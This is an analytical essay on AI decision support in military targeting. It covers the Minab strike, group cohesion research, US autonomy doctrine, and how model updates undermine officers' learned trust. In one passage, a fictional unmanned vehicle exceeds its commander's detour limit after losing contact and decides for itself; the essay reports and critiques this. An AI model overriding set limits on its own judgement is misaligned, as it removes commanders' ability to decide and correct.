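On 11 March, Reuters (2026) quoted two sources who said that outdated targeting data might be responsible for the strike, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. According to the New York Times, investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and suspected a common human error. A week later, former military officials and others told Semafor that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images of the compound, according to Newser's *Human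 Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

Later reports described missed chances to correct the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it to choose targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

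In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. That headline goes further than the findings, which list AI as one of several contributing factors. Members of Congress said that investigators had reportedly submitted their report in April (Egypt Independent, 2026). But in October, Bloomberg reported that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

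The "human error" of March and the "reliance on AI" of September can both be true. People had listed the site in a database as a military target and failed to update the entry. Software that drew on the database would repeat the error, and so would an officer who checked the software's suggestion against the same entry. Another minute of review would have helped only if the officer had used it to look at a recent image or find the analyst's note.

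The override formula treats c, the share of errors that people correct, as a property of the reviewer, but at Minab it depended on whether the right information could reach the reviewer. This partly supports using more software, since Maven is meant to bring scattered data together, and a better-connected system might have displayed the note beside the target. It also supports keeping an old target off the day's list until somebody has looked at it again, even if the software can process it quickly. According to CNN's sources, officials had received that advice and ignored it.

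### What would have happened without the machine

Minab would be evidence against AI targeting if planners without Maven would have spared the school, but they might have struck it too. In May 1999, long before Maven existed, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used outdated maps and databases. But a smaller staff working at the old pace might have struck only 100 targets on the first day, and the compound in Minab might have been left out or might have been near the top of the list.

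Software can reduce the error rate and still increase the number of errors. Suppose planners once chose 100 targets a day, of which 2% were mistakes, and software lets them choose 1,000 a day, of which 1% are mistakes. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrongful strikes has risen from two a day to ten. Whether the campaign causes less harm overall depends on whether striking faster shortens the war, which cannot be determined by investigating a single strike.

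The Vincennes investigators had the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony, but they disagreed about whether reading the altitude correctly would have changed the outcome. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not decisive, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him and not answering his warnings. He also argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as hostile. If Crowe was right, the crew might still have shot down the airliner with a better display, but might have spared it if headquarters had not presumed every Iranian aircraft to be hostile.

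How Aegis would have performed on its own is just as hard to say. In its fully automatic mode, it fires on any track that meets conditions its crew has set. If those conditions had been narrow, it would not have fired on the airliner, but it might have fired sooner if they had reflected the crew's own assumptions. The machine's performance alone, M in the centaur claim, would have depended on judgements that people made before the aircraft took off.

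These cases are also unrepresentative, because governments investigate disasters. The public record therefore contains the times when a person approved a wrong recommendation or misread a correct one. It rarely contains the times when an officer saw that a yellow box marked a school bus and moved on, or rejected a real launcher that later fired. Petrov's decision in 1983 is an exception, and it became famous because the alarm was so serious.

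Maven handles a target from detection through approval to damage assessment, so it could store each recommendation, each change a person made and how long they took. The military could count how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestions during Epic Fury, and have analysts with newer images re-examine a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones. That would give rough values for c and f in a real war. It would also show whether the rejection rate fell over time, as one would expect if tired officers were getting used to approving suggestions without checking them.

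## Organisational cohesion, trust and the shape of the staff

On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody followed this up. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had noted the changes at the site, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. In both cases somebody had useful information and the organisation failed to act on it. Soldiers have long attributed the difference between good and bad units to cohesion, meaning the bonds between a group's members and their commitment to a shared task. If cohesion also determines whether people work well with software, armies should put as much care into forming teams as into buying the software.

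### Task cohesion and social cohesion

Psychologists distinguish task cohesion, a shared commitment to the job, from social cohesion, the members' liking for one another. A targeting cell of old friends who care little about accuracy has strong social cohesion but weak task cohesion, while the reverse is true of a cell of near strangers who are determined not to hit the wrong building.

*The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995), a study for the US Army, combined 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people. It included only objective measures of performance or ratings by someone outside the group. More cohesive groups did better in 61 of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.25. If cohesion and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the more cohesive half of teams would also be in the better-performing half, compared with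 50% if the two were unrelated.

In 43 of the tests, researchers measured the cohesion that a group already had. The correlation with performance varied with the type of group.

| Type of group | Tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sports teams | 8 | 0.54 |
| Military groups | 10 | 0.23 |
| Other existing groups | 13 | 0.20 |
| Groups formed for the study | 12 | 0.16 |

Anyone who expects a headquarters to work like a championship team will therefore probably overrate cohesion.

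Mullen and Copper also compared how far each study's questionnaire or experiment dealt with liking, pride in the group or commitment to the task. Only commitment to the task independently predicted a stronger link between cohesion and performance, and in the experiments that result was marginal. A later meta-analysis of 195 results, *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, also found that task cohesion is more closely related to performance than social cohesion is, but that group pride mattered more than expected. It found that the relationship is changing in teams with modern characteristics, so the older figures may not apply to a staff that works through software.

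Success may also produce cohesion. Seven of the studies in the 1995 analysis measured both at more than one time. Early cohesion correlated at 0.25 with later performance, while early performance correlated at 0.51 with later cohesion. When Mullen and Copper estimated the separate influence of each on the other, the figures fell to 0.08 and 0.36. They advise caution about these estimates, but a visitor who finds that the members of a successful staff get on very well could easily mistake a result of their success for its cause. Cohesion probably does have some effect of its own, because the other 23 tests were experiments that created more or less cohesive groups, and these still gave an average correlation of 0.22.

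Research on soldiers often blurs the distinctions that matter most in a headquarters, such as the one between bonds among peers and bonds with superiors. A captain's friendship with other captains is weak evidence of whether that captain will contradict a colonel. *Longitudinal studies on cohesion in a military context*, a systematic review, identified 18 articles on what cohesion leads to over time. All of them covered bonds within the unit, but only six included questions about vertical cohesion, the bonds between leaders and subordinates. Most of the articles that covered several kinds of cohesion merged them into one score.

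### How cohesion could help people catch errors

A staff with settled habits knows who checks what. One officer checks the date of the satellite image and another checks whether the weapon suits the weather. Psychologists call this kind of shared knowledge team cognition. In a newly formed staff, each officer may assume that someone else has done the check. Niler et al. (2023), in *Conditioning team cognition*, cite research linking team cognition to performance in many kinds of team, and note that it often lets members coordinate without talking.

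People can know one another's jobs without being a close group. Mullen and Copper tested whether cohesion matters more when work requires close interaction, as it should if cohesion makes interaction smoother. The correlation between cohesion and performance was 0.25 for such work and 0.22 for other work, a difference that was not statistically significant. A commander might therefore gain much of the benefit of staff knowing one another's jobs by writing down who is responsible for each check.

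Cohesion could also make people more willing to speak up. An officer who expects a fair hearing can more easily object to the software's top-ranked plan, or to a superior who likes it. The staff might then correct more of the software's errors, but they might also reject more of its correct answers, because confident officers voice their mistaken doubts as well as their sound ones.

In the meta-analysis *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (2003), teams that disagreed more about their work performed worse, although textbooks had suggested that such disagreement was useful. Failing teams have more to argue about, so poor performance may have caused some of the conflict. An objection that a staff settles in a minute is also different from an argument that lasts for months. Even so, frequent arguments are weak evidence that a staff is thinking well.

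A third possible benefit comes from keeping the same people together. An officer using very accurate software has few errors to learn from, but if ten officers tell one another what went wrong, each can learn from about ten times as many. They must first find out about the errors, and then be willing to admit that they accepted a wrong output, which is easier to admit among people who trust one another.

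Research on cohesion does not test this argument directly. Mullen and Copper found a closer link between cohesion and performance in existing groups than in artificial ones, but this does not show that long-standing groups perform better. What a staff has learned can also go out of date. Programmers revised Maven in 90-day cycles, so a weakness that officers learned to watch for in spring might be gone by autumn, with a new one in its place. The officers who knew the old weakness may also have moved to new postings by then.

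### When a close group shares a mistake

Cohesion can also make a second reviewer useless. If two officers each catch 60% of the software's wrong recommendations, judge independently, and can each stop a strike, together they catch 84%. If the second officer trusts the first instead of checking, they catch only 60%, although the log still shows two approvals. Friendship could make the second officer more confident about objecting, or less likely to check.

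Independence also means that officers together reject more correct recommendations. If each officer wrongly rejects 5% of them, two independent officers will reject almost 10% between them. With software that is right 97% of the time, adding the second officer would lower the team's accuracy from about 94% to about 90%. The second officer would be worth adding only if a wrong approval did more than about six times as much harm as a wrong veto.

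Groupthink, described by the psychologist Irving Janis in 1972, is the best-known account of how close groups go wrong. The laboratory experiment *Groupthink* tested it by varying group cohesion and the quality of decision procedures. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst decisions and showed little disagreement. The support for Janis was mixed, and these results came from an analysis that redefined the categories of cohesion, so they are suggestive at best. Still, they imply that a close staff should have a procedure for challenging its first idea, such as having one officer argue against the top-ranked plan.

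Software could make such a procedure more necessary. Group discussion often strengthens what members already believe instead of bringing out facts that only one of them knows. If everyone has read the same machine-written summary, they may start with the same belief and have fewer separate facts to contribute. People can also misplace their trust in a colleague, as happened on the Vincennes.

### Trust in the institution

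A close-knit targeting cell still depends on databases, software and orders from elsewhere. In the RUSI paper *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) draw on earlier research and on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry. They say that people trust an AI system when they have positive expectations of its behaviour, whether or not it has motives.

Balis and O'Neill divide trust in the system into five parts: the army's purpose in using it, the data that go in, how it processes them, its output, and the organisation around it. They say that the parts multiply, so a complete lack of trust in any one reduces the total to zero. An officer may think the software ranks targets well and still refuse to act on its ranking because nobody maintains the target database.

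They consider trust in the organisation the hardest part and arguably the most critical. One reason is that software can fail in ways its supervisor is not qualified to notice. An air battle manager may not realise that cloud will blind an infrared sensor, so the organisation needs someone who does to see the plan in time.

People often trust a machine because they trust the person behind it. Balis and O'Neill report that French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army began packing parachutes by machine. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with one of its parachutes, chosen at random. This worked because the supervisor shared the risk, which the developer of targeting software does not. Balis and O'Neill also describe a BT project to replace Britain's telephone network, in which an AI decision tool worked best when the longest-serving engineers, who might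 have been expected to distrust it, worked alongside the data experts. Both stories come from interviews, and neither involved a measured comparison.

Multiplying the five parts gives the highest score to an organisation that trusts everything. Before Minab, the problem was too much trust in an old database entry. Balis and O'Neill recognise the danger of "trust and forget" and suggest checking that AI systems remain trustworthy throughout their service, as air forces check that aircraft remain airworthy. Such checks could justify trust in the institution in a way that a campaign to make officers feel more comfortable with AI could not.

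Armies also differ in what they will trust. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 18 people about automation in command and control: 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. They chose officers from both headquarters and units to compare their outlooks. They argue that an army's culture affects both the benefits its officers see in a technology and the resistance that reformers must overcome. For example, in 1940 France had tanks that were in many respects better than Germany's, but its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive, so they kept to defensive plans and used the tanks accordingly.

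Cohesion can be an obstacle, because members of a threatened branch may unite against the change. Eighteen interviews can show a range of attitudes, but not how common each is in the Australian Army or whether officers with favourable attitudes would make better decisions with the software.

### The people between developers and users

Some members of a human-machine team are civilians. At a panel described by the University of Exeter, the sociologist Anthony King said that civilian technicians had deployed into operational headquarters to make AI work. He calls the wider partnership between armed forces and technology firms a "military-tech complex". His book *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 120 people in the United States, Britain and Israel to examine how armed forces have used AI over the past decade. He concludes that AI will not replace human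 commanders.

Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reports that King rejects the idea of human-machine teaming because it treats systems as equal to people. On that view, the bonds that matter are between people, including officers and company engineers. An engineer in a headquarters has a different employer and career from the officers, and the company may set its own limits on what it will do. Balis and O'Neill note that Google's employees forced the company to withdraw from a military contract in 2018.

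King's interviews are good evidence of how organisations have changed, but they do not measure whether decisions improved. The reviewer Alnajar sees an unresolved tension between King's thesis and his evidence from Gaza, where the Israeli system Gospel greatly increased the pace of targeting, which had been 50 to 100 targets a year. Officers who receive targets so much faster may keep their formal authority but do a very different job.

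In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) use the term "integrators" for the people who link developers with users, in this case of AI that advises political and military leaders on whether to go to war. An integrator joins the discussion before anyone builds the system, tells leaders what is feasible and tells developers how leaders will use it. Later the integrator fits the tested system into the existing process, alongside other intelligence, and makes sure that users can question its output. Someone must also plan for shutting it down. People seldom notice the integrator when this work goes well, and they usually blame a design fault or user error when it goes badly.

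Müller and colleagues give two historical examples. The first working aeroplane flew in 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917, and the first to do so died five days later trying again. Carriers became practical only after engineers had made ships, aircraft and arresting ropes work together. In 1942, Japanese forces repeatedly used the same codewords for places. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues attribute the Japanese failure to poor integration, above all the poor education of the code's users.

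These examples illustrate the role but cannot show that appointing an integrator improves results, because Müller and colleagues identify the integrators afterwards by what went right or wrong. The histories of Patriot and Maven provide some support, since only Maven's users had much say while programmers were developing the software. Advice on going to war is harder to improve in this way, because a government that strikes first on a machine's advice will never know what would have happened if it had waited. A navy, by contrast, can discover that its code has failed when the enemy acts on a secret message.

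### Replacing the numbered staff

NATO headquarters divide their staff into branches numbered J1 to J9. J1 handles personnel, J2 intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics and J5 plans, and the rest cover communications, training, finance and relations with civilians. Critics often call this arrangement Napoleonic, and Balis and O'Neill write that today's forces still resemble the professional armies of post-Napoleonic Europe. In a traditional hierarchy, each layer checks and authorises information before releasing it.

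Balis and O'Neill expect AI to make headquarters smaller and flatter, with more information passing directly between teams. Companies have found that they make better use of AI when they are organised this way. The boundary between J3, which runs current operations, and J5, which plans future ones, looks especially outdated, because software that can draft a new plan in minutes leaves little gap between the two. Some reformers would abolish the numbered branches, and others would give civilians senior positions with authority over decisions.

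In *From Reliability to Fit*, an article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, Pfaff (2026) makes the related argument that hierarchical roles and sequential procedures are good at producing action but less good at revising a staff's picture of a changing situation. Although an army can check whether software recognises vehicles correctly, it cannot check a prediction of enemy intentions in advance, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. Pfaff therefore wants commanders to ask how well the whole system of people, software and procedures fits its environment.

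He divides this "cognitive fit" into three parts. For a mobile missile launcher, representational fit means the staff can see the launcher and the relevant facts about it without being overwhelmed by data. Inferential fit means people and software together produce a plausible explanation of why it is there. Adaptive fit means that if the launcher turns out to be a decoy, the staff changes how it interprets the next one. In a longer monograph, Pfaff (2026) presents these measures as a practical way to assess such systems. But the article reports no trial of them and sets no threshold for acceptable fit, so two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same staff.

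Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters once organised its staff around four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) instead of the numbered branches, but then went back to the branches. According to Balis and O'Neill, a 2021 exercise with AI decision-support tools revealed weaknesses in the numbered system, and the headquarters had to adapt partway through to work better with other agencies. No second headquarters faced the same problem with a different structure, so the exercise cannot show which structure works better.

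A British Army brigade completed parts of its planning process ten times faster when it tested automated methods, according to an interview with the Army's chief data officer. If those parts had taken half the total time, the whole process would still have taken 55% as long as before.

Shrinking the staff might increase its cohesion. Mullen and Copper found a stronger link between cohesion and performance in smaller groups. One essay in Ares & Athena's *Machine Learning*, a 2024 collection from a British Army think tank, cites King's earlier argument that cohesion exists mainly in the platoon because all its members know each other. The number of possible pairs rises from 190 in a group of 20 to nearly two million in a group of 2,000. The members of a targeting cell the size of the one that used Maven in exercises could all know each other, as they do in a platoon, which was not possible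 in its 2003 predecessor.

Balis and O'Neill envisage several small headquarters near the front, with other functions spread out behind them, because one large headquarters is easier for the enemy to find and destroy. The essay in Ares & Athena warns that dispersal deprives infantry of the physical and emotional support that sustains their will to fight. Staff officers face different pressures, but they may also find it harder to build trust if they know each other only as voices on a network.

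Balis and O'Neill give several reasons not to cut staff as far as technology permits. A headquarters needs spare people in case some are killed, and it must be able to keep working if its AI fails or loses officers' trust. Faster planning could also turn into a 24-hour cycle, and a staff of 20 working eight-hour shifts would have only six or seven people on duty at a time, hardly enough for separate specialists to check weapons, weather and intelligence. Future commanders learn by serving on staffs, so a smaller headquarters has to keep some posts where they can gain experience.

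Flattening the hierarchy could also weaken mission command. If software shows a general what every platoon is doing, the general may be tempted to direct the platoons personally instead of letting their commanders decide how to carry out the general's intent. Flattening also removes people who checked information, however slowly, on its way up, so an army that abolishes their posts needs to find out which errors they were catching.

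### Testing the cohesion claim

None of these studies varied cohesion and then measured how well people made decisions with a machine. Mullen and Copper's 23 experimental tests varied cohesion, but only in groups of people. The laboratory experiments on machine advice varied the advice or how software presented it, usually to people working alone. The studies of armed forces relied on interviews, historical examples and argument. Wilcox and Metcalf call the true impact of generative AI on human thinking and decision making "unexplored".

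The claim that cohesion decides whether a human-machine team succeeds rests on individual cases and an analogy with human teams. The analogy supports only a weaker claim, because a correlation of 0.25 between cohesion and performance means that cohesion accounts for about 6% of the variation in how human teams perform. The accuracy of the machine and the information available to its reviewers probably matter much more. There is little reason to expect friendship alone to help much, but commitment to the task may help, especially if the staff has clear procedures for checking and dissent.

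A trial like DASH could test the claim. Organisers could randomly assign some operators to train for several weeks in fixed crews and others to change crews every day, with the same hours of practice for everyone. Every crew would then use the same software with planted errors, and the organisers would count how many errors each crew corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. Runs without the software would show whether cohesion matters more when a machine is involved.

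Such a trial would need about 75 crews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of cohesion as large as the one in Mullen and Copper's experiments. The wargame that compared experts with language models had only 48 teams.

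## Doctrine, training and the difficulty of reproducing a good team

An army that finds a crew that outperforms its software still has to produce other crews as good. Armies normally spread good practice through training and doctrine, the published guidance on how a force operates. Officers cannot yet learn much from either about working with a particular machine, and the machine may change before they have learned how it behaves.

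### What doctrine asks of the officer

In the earlier example, an officer receives a ranked list of aircraft that could strike a missile launcher. For an officer in another headquarters to do the job the same way, both need to know who checks which parts of the recommendation, how long they have, and whether they may refuse it without asking a superior.

The US Army's main publication on mission command, ADP 6-0, is most helpful for deciding when to refuse a machine's plan. It calls for disciplined initiative, which means that subordinates act within the commander's intent even when their orders no longer fit the situation. An officer could reasonably rely on this principle to reject a plan that would defeat the commander's purpose. But the principle was written for relations between people, and it does not cover whether to check the age of the satellite image or how long to spend doing so.

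The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that it does not explain what levels are appropriate. The directive also requires the weapon's display to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators to have clear procedures for switching functions off. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this when the military need is urgent.

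The definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closest to setting a time limit. It requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This fixes the last moment at which an operator can act, but it does not guarantee any time to check. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could be able to stop an engagement and still not know whether to do so.

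The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out much of the software in a headquarters. This exclusion is awkward because the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include functions such as alerting operators to potential targets and ranking selected ones, and Maven does similar work. If a missile launcher's own computer performs these functions, the operator needs certified training, but the directive may not apply if a planning tool performs them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, and changing doctrine and training to match.

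Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this, and it sets out an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Defense Secretary in a letter that a hurried rewrite could weaken safeguards against attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He asked how the new version would guard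 against both faulty weapons and bad targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The 90 days ran out in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update.

Congress has also taken up the gap. A House draft of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

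Britain's Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), is meant to guide thinking about future forces, not to instruct a working headquarters, so it does not tell an officer how long to spend on a recommendation. The word "team" may even obscure how hard such a group is to build. In the Swiss study *What, Why and When?* (2024), Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto ask whether the word fits a group in which one member is a machine, since a team usually means people who share a goal and feel solidarity. They also note that far more is known about building teams of people than about building teams that include highly autonomous machines.

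Chinese military writers on human-machine hybrid command commonly assign the art of command to people and calculation to machines, much like the American centaur. Some also expect combat to become too fast for human thought, as Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). These are theorists' views, and China does not publish the regulations its headquarters follow, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese staff officer has clearer instructions than an American one. China's diplomacy doesn't make this clear either. In 2018 it backed a ban on autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost no plausible weapon, and in 2024 it declined to sign a declaration calling for human control over military AI.

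### Commanding a machine by intent

Some writers want to extend mission command to machines. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) contrast their proposal with "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. They define control as a human directly overseeing a system's actions and being able to intervene in them. Under meaningful human command, the commander instead states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine chooses how to carry out the mission within those bounds.

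Their case against control is partly practical, since an enemy can jam the link that supervision depends on, and a machine that waits for approval loses the speed that made it attractive. They also accept that mission command does not fully apply to machines. Drawing on an earlier assessment, they judge that machines can meet the Army's principles of competence and risk acceptance, but can meet shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative only in some circumstances. Mutual trust does not apply, because a machine cannot return a commander's confidence.

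Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and the commander decides to send the casualty to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the second runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the second and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a detour would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend a course of action.

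On the way, dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on and sends a short report. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

These orders are far more precise about who decides what than existing doctrine is. A headquarters could write similar ones for planning software. For example, the software might be allowed to reassign one surveillance drone but need approval to take an aircraft off a planned strike. It might also be barred from putting a target on the day's list if the latest image was more than a month old, a rule whose value is clear after Minab.

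The story also shows the proposal's weak point. If the journey was due to take an hour, the detour added a little over four minutes against the commander's limit of three, which is a trivial breach. But the order did not cover what to do if the commander could not be reached, and the vehicle decided that itself. By the time the commander could refuse, refusing meant turning the vehicle round with a dying soldier inside. Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. It might have been, but they also chose how the story ended. If the detour had crossed ground within range of enemy guns, the same reasoning could have killed the casualty.

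A better order would provide for the lost link, perhaps by allowing detours of up to 10% while the casualty was stable. But Goldfarb and Lindsay would object to any scheme that fixes judgement beforehand, because commanders can't foresee every such case.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University go further by proposing to build the commander's preferences into the software. They argue that a human who only approves or vetoes the final strike comes in too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Their model treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, from things that rarely change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, to fast reactions to events. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the risk and the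 conditions. In the launcher case, it might let the software switch drones freely while keeping the list of protected sites fixed.

Annett and Giordano have identified a real difficulty, but they report no trial of the model. Under their approach, whoever sets the weights would also make the important decision, perhaps months earlier and in an office far from the fighting. An officer on duty who thought the weights were wrong would need to understand them and have the authority to change them.

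### Why a good team is hard to copy

Orders alone cannot tell an officer when to doubt a machine, because much of that knowledge is tacit, and people can use it without being able to write it down. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, compares it to knowing a colleague's strengths and weaknesses after years of working together. He wants people to build this instinct by training with machines repeatedly under realistic conditions.

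Ryseff doubts that it helps much to have the software explain how it reached its answer. He argues that an officer who does not know how to find the right answer may only conclude from the explanation that the software has been thorough, while an officer who does know does not need it. This argument is too strong, since an explanation can remind a competent officer of something they forgot to check, and the laboratory evidence on explanations is mixed. His claim that officers learn how a machine tends to behave by using it is more convincing.

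Those habits can be very odd. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, examined raw test results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems on tasks graded by how long they take human experts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's general ability, and an officer who had learned to trust the older model on the short task would have been surprised when the newer one failed.

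Soldiers who are familiar with a machine can also misunderstand why it behaves as it does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because a software quirk makes it favour a familiar beacon. The soldiers could easily conclude that it is fond of the sergeant and start treating it like a dog. That explanation would predict the vehicle's behaviour quite well, but would stop doing so if the sergeant changed beacons.

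Suppose an officer serves two years in a post and the company replaces the model in the planning software every four months. An officer who arrives on the day of a replacement will work with six versions. If it takes two months to learn how each version behaves, the officer will spend half the posting with software they don't yet know. Programmers revised Maven in 90-day cycles, so a four-month interval is not extreme.

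Learning is slower with better models because they make fewer errors to learn from. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a week from a model that is right 97% of the time will see only about 26 errors before the next replacement. If one in ten of those errors involves weather, the officer will see two or three weather errors, which is hardly enough to notice a pattern.

A software update can also turn good habits into bad ones. Suppose a program's recommendations are right 92% of the time. Plans to use an infrared weapon in cloud make up 5% of its recommendations, and they are always wrong. An experienced officer has noticed this and replaces those plans with sound ones. Then a new version takes the forecast into account and gets those cases right, but nobody tells the officer, who keeps replacing its plans with worse ones.

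| | Software alone | Software with the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 97% |
| New version | 97% | 92% |

The software has improved by five points and the team has got worse by five, even though the officer has done exactly what they learned from experience. A newcomer who accepted every recommendation would now beat the veteran. The usual ways of passing on expertise are therefore risky. A handover note from the veteran about infrared weapons and cloud will be wrong within four months, and the successor may have no way of knowing.

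Rules on testing do not prevent this. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon's software changes, to confirm that safety features still work. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, which is sensible but makes further changes more likely. The services must review operator training periodically, but nothing in the directive requires operators to requalify after each update. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 forbids vendors to materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone in government should therefore know when the system has changed, but that person may be a contracting official who never speaks to the targeting cell. The memorandum also directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, which would give officers even more versions to learn.

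Secrecy also slows learning. Officers who train on unclassified substitutes, as in the Air Force's planning trials, learn how software behaves with tidy, invented spreadsheets, but it may fail differently with real intelligence. A good list of the software's faults would show an enemy how to hide, so a more useful list is likely to be shared with fewer people.

Finally, officers may lose the ability to plan without the machine, the last of Bainbridge's worries about automation. A staff that cannot draw up its own plan has little to compare the software's plan with. Either an enemy or a dispute in Washington could deprive a staff of a familiar model. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

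### What forces are doing about it

The Pentagon has put most of its visible effort into access. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel commercial AI models, with free training for everyone. Adoption has been fast for a workforce of about three million. Nichols reports that the platform reached 1.5 million users in six months, helped by a poster in the Pentagon in the style of Uncle Sam.

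The figure counts people who have used the platform, but doesn't measure how often they check its answers or whether they catch its mistakes. Short courses raise some concern because, in the experiment with 9,000 adults, people with a little AI background changed their answers on its advice more readily than people with almost none. A course that builds confidence in the tool could therefore increase the number of errors people accept. The June memorandum also ordered a curriculum within 120 days that covers the limits of current AI as well as its uses. Whether the curriculum helps will depend on how specific it is, because nobody would have learned about infrared weapons and cloud from a warning that AI makes mistakes.

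CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) gives advice closer to what a headquarters needs. It recommends thorough training, safeguards against biased data and automation bias, and a clear scope for each system, so that users know what it is meant to do and where they should stop relying on it. Scope is the most useful of these for an officer in a hurry, because a limit such as "Do not use this tool to choose weapons in cloud" takes two seconds to read. But somebody has to discover such limits and revise them with each version of the system.

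Army Cyber Command has begun to make such decisions task by task. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports how the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process at a conference in October 2026. Staff watch AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) perform routine work, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. For now, every group of agents checks in with its human team daily, and each agent has the same work role as a human. Because directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities, the command has had to work out much of this for itself.

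This is the clearest published example of a force deciding who may do what, and the force can tighten or loosen oversight as it learns. Eubank did not say what evidence the board requires or whether an agent loses its permission when its model changes. He also said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking the work took a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, one person would need more than two weeks to review two days' output. At that rate a daily check-in cannot be a full review, so the board is in effect deciding how much unreviewed work the command will accept.

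Nichols would organise AI agents in a similar way across the Pentagon, under human commanders who qualify them on real missions and bear the responsibility, since an agent cannot answer for its actions. His experience comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents on computers in his basement to find underpriced hardware before scalpers do. It shows that one patient person can learn to convey intent to agents, though the most he risks is overpaying for hardware.

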